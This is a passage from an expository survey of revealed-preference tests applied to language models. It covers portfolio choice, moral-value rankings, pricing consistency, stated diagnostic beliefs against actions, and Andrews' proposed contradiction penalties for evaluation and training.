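The evidence on assigned roles conflicts. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of different ages, genders, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and found no significant effect on the CCEI. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

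### Do language models have stable rankings?

Other studies give models pairs of options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Buchanan and Foster prove that a model's answer probabilities for any one prompt fit a random utility model exactly. This is a one-step version of the second section's result that some reward explains any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Testable restrictions appear only when related options occur in several prompts.

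The models did well on some of these restrictions. They always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings of three portfolios were nearly always consistent. Eleven models scored at least 0.95 for consistency, where 1 means no violations, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

However, these scores are averages over both orders of presentation. Suppose a portfolio's quality adds 1 to the log odds of choosing it over another, and being listed first adds 2. The model then chooses the better portfolio 95% of the time when it comes first, but only 27% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the log odds removes the effect of position and recovers the preference, but position still affects the answer a user gets from asking once. When the two portfolios were identical, most of the models strongly favored one position.

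Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed the odds between the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. An entropy-regularized agent with one fixed utility would score 1 in a one-off choice, because its odds between two options depend only on their utilities.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether improving an option makes models choose it more often. The study used seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed if its rate of choosing the statement over a given alternative never fell as the statement improved. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. These answers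 can form a cycle, in which a model chooses a weak version over another statement, that statement over a stronger version, and the stronger version over the weak one.

A model can also pass this test by not responding to the differences. If it rejects all seven versions every time, its rate never falls, so it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend, 58%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3% of comparisons, but 86% of its comparisons had a significant trend.

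The evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent is mixed. Reasoning raised the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it also made significant trends rarer. It lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral dilemmas at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fit the model's choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model, severity and order, but the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 of these. GPT-5.2 had a single ranking in 10 of its 12 combinations, the most of any model.

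### Different questions about the same preference

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used dollar amounts, which allow a stricter test than rankings. They gave each model a description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotels.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and the tickets cost $250 and $320. The second flight is the better deal by $30, because it leaves the traveler $80 ahead instead of $50. If we ask the model how much the second ticket's price could rise before the traveler became indifferent between the flights, its answer should be $30.

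Ford and colleagues gave six models 300 such questions, asking each model every question 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups and tested whether one set of dollar values could explain a model's average answers in each group. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, failed in all nine groups. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four.

With enough repetitions, a test like this would detect discrepancies of even a few cents, so Ford and colleagues also measured the size of the failures. After fitting the best possible values, the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of questions clearly favored opposite options.

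These results concern the models' judgments of someone else's preferences, not what the models would choose. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so the results also don't show whether paraphrasing would change the answers. Rawat concludes more generally that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

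### Do stated beliefs match actions?

An observer who is free to assume any beliefs for a person can explain any decision, as the umbrella example in the second section showed. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead asked language models for their beliefs and tested whether those beliefs could explain the models' actions. They gave the models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

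They allowed any utility that depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. Without that restriction, a utility that rewarded whatever the model did would explain any behavior.

Two restrictions follow. The first is that once we know the stated probability, the model's action should not further help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model puts the probability of illness at 30% for a large group of patients but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often than the rest, the model used information that its stated probability left out. The second is that a higher stated probability should shift the model toward actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

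Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first restriction. The violations were often small. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. Random error in the stated probabilities could also cause such violations, because the action would then reflect the model's belief more accurately than the stated probability.

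The other restriction held more often. In 9 of the 16 combinations, actions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six more were consistent with no shift at some probabilities, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the restriction.

Yamin and colleagues also reworded the prompt to tell the models how their stated probabilities would be scored. This changed the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the same question again did, but it changed Llama's answers much more.

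### What "Revealed Rationality" proposes

Andrews proposes using tests like these to evaluate language models and to train them by penalizing contradictions. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the tests only compare a model's answers with one another. Andrews proves properties of the penalties but reports no experiments with models.

The first of its three tests concerns probabilities. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, those probabilities imply a fair price of 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.10 and returns $1 whatever happens. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of stakes, found by linear programming. Here it is 5 cents, because the loss is 10 cents on two $1 bets.

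For choices from budgets, the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI. A third test combines beliefs and utility. Suppose a person can buy assets that pay $1 if it rains or $1 if it is sunny. When the rain asset costs twice as much as the sun asset, the person buys 10 of the rain asset and 5 of the sun asset. When both cost the same, the person buys 8 of the rain asset and 10 of the sun asset. These purchases satisfy GARP. But if an extra dollar never becomes worth more to the person as they get richer, the first purchase implies that they think rain is at least twice as likely as sun, while the second implies that they think rain is no more likely than sun.

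Andrews measures such failures by ignoring small differences between payoffs. Here the contradiction disappears if we ignore the difference between 8 and 10, so the index is 0.8. Andrews found no study that had run this test on language models.

All three tests are exhaustive, so if a set of answers passes, no further test of the same answers can show that they don't fit the theory. The linear programs for rewards in the earlier sections are also exhaustive. But a model that passes could still have terrible aims, as Andrews stresses, so the penalties can't replace other forms of training.

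Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers. This assumes that the wording shouldn't matter. If we included the wording in the description of the state, a different answer to each paraphrase would no longer be a contradiction, just as the heron's full history explained away its changes of mind. Ignoring the wording seems reasonable for a financial adviser, but a change in wording can also change the meaning, so someone has to check that the paraphrases describe the same problem.

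### One-off choices and sequential behavior

All the studies of people and language models in this section test one-off choices. In the budget experiments, a model may see its earlier answers, but how it divides the points in one round doesn't affect the exchange rates in the next. In the medical tasks, deferring doesn't lead to another examination. These studies therefore don't test whether a Markov reward explains behavior in a known decision process. A model could rank portfolios with perfect consistency but, when managing one for a year, keep buying and selling the same shares in a way that no reward on its holdings would explain.

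*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer, with a test for agents that decide when to stop gathering information. The test checks a set of convex inequalities, which takes much less computation than solving the agent's problem again for every candidate cost. But, as the seventh section explained, such tests treat the whole stopping rule as a single choice, so they can't check each decision to continue.

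A direct test would be easiest with an artificial agent in a simulated environment. The experimenter sets the transition probabilities and so doesn't have to estimate them. They can also start the agent in any state, which avoids missing observations for some states, and restart it with no memory of earlier trials.

For example, an experimenter could have an entropy-regularized program control the heron on the river, with and without the flood, and apply the sixth section's test of the crossing odds, which needed about 1,040 observations in the example there. The experimenter could collect these by restarting the program, whereas a real heron making one choice a day would take at least three years.
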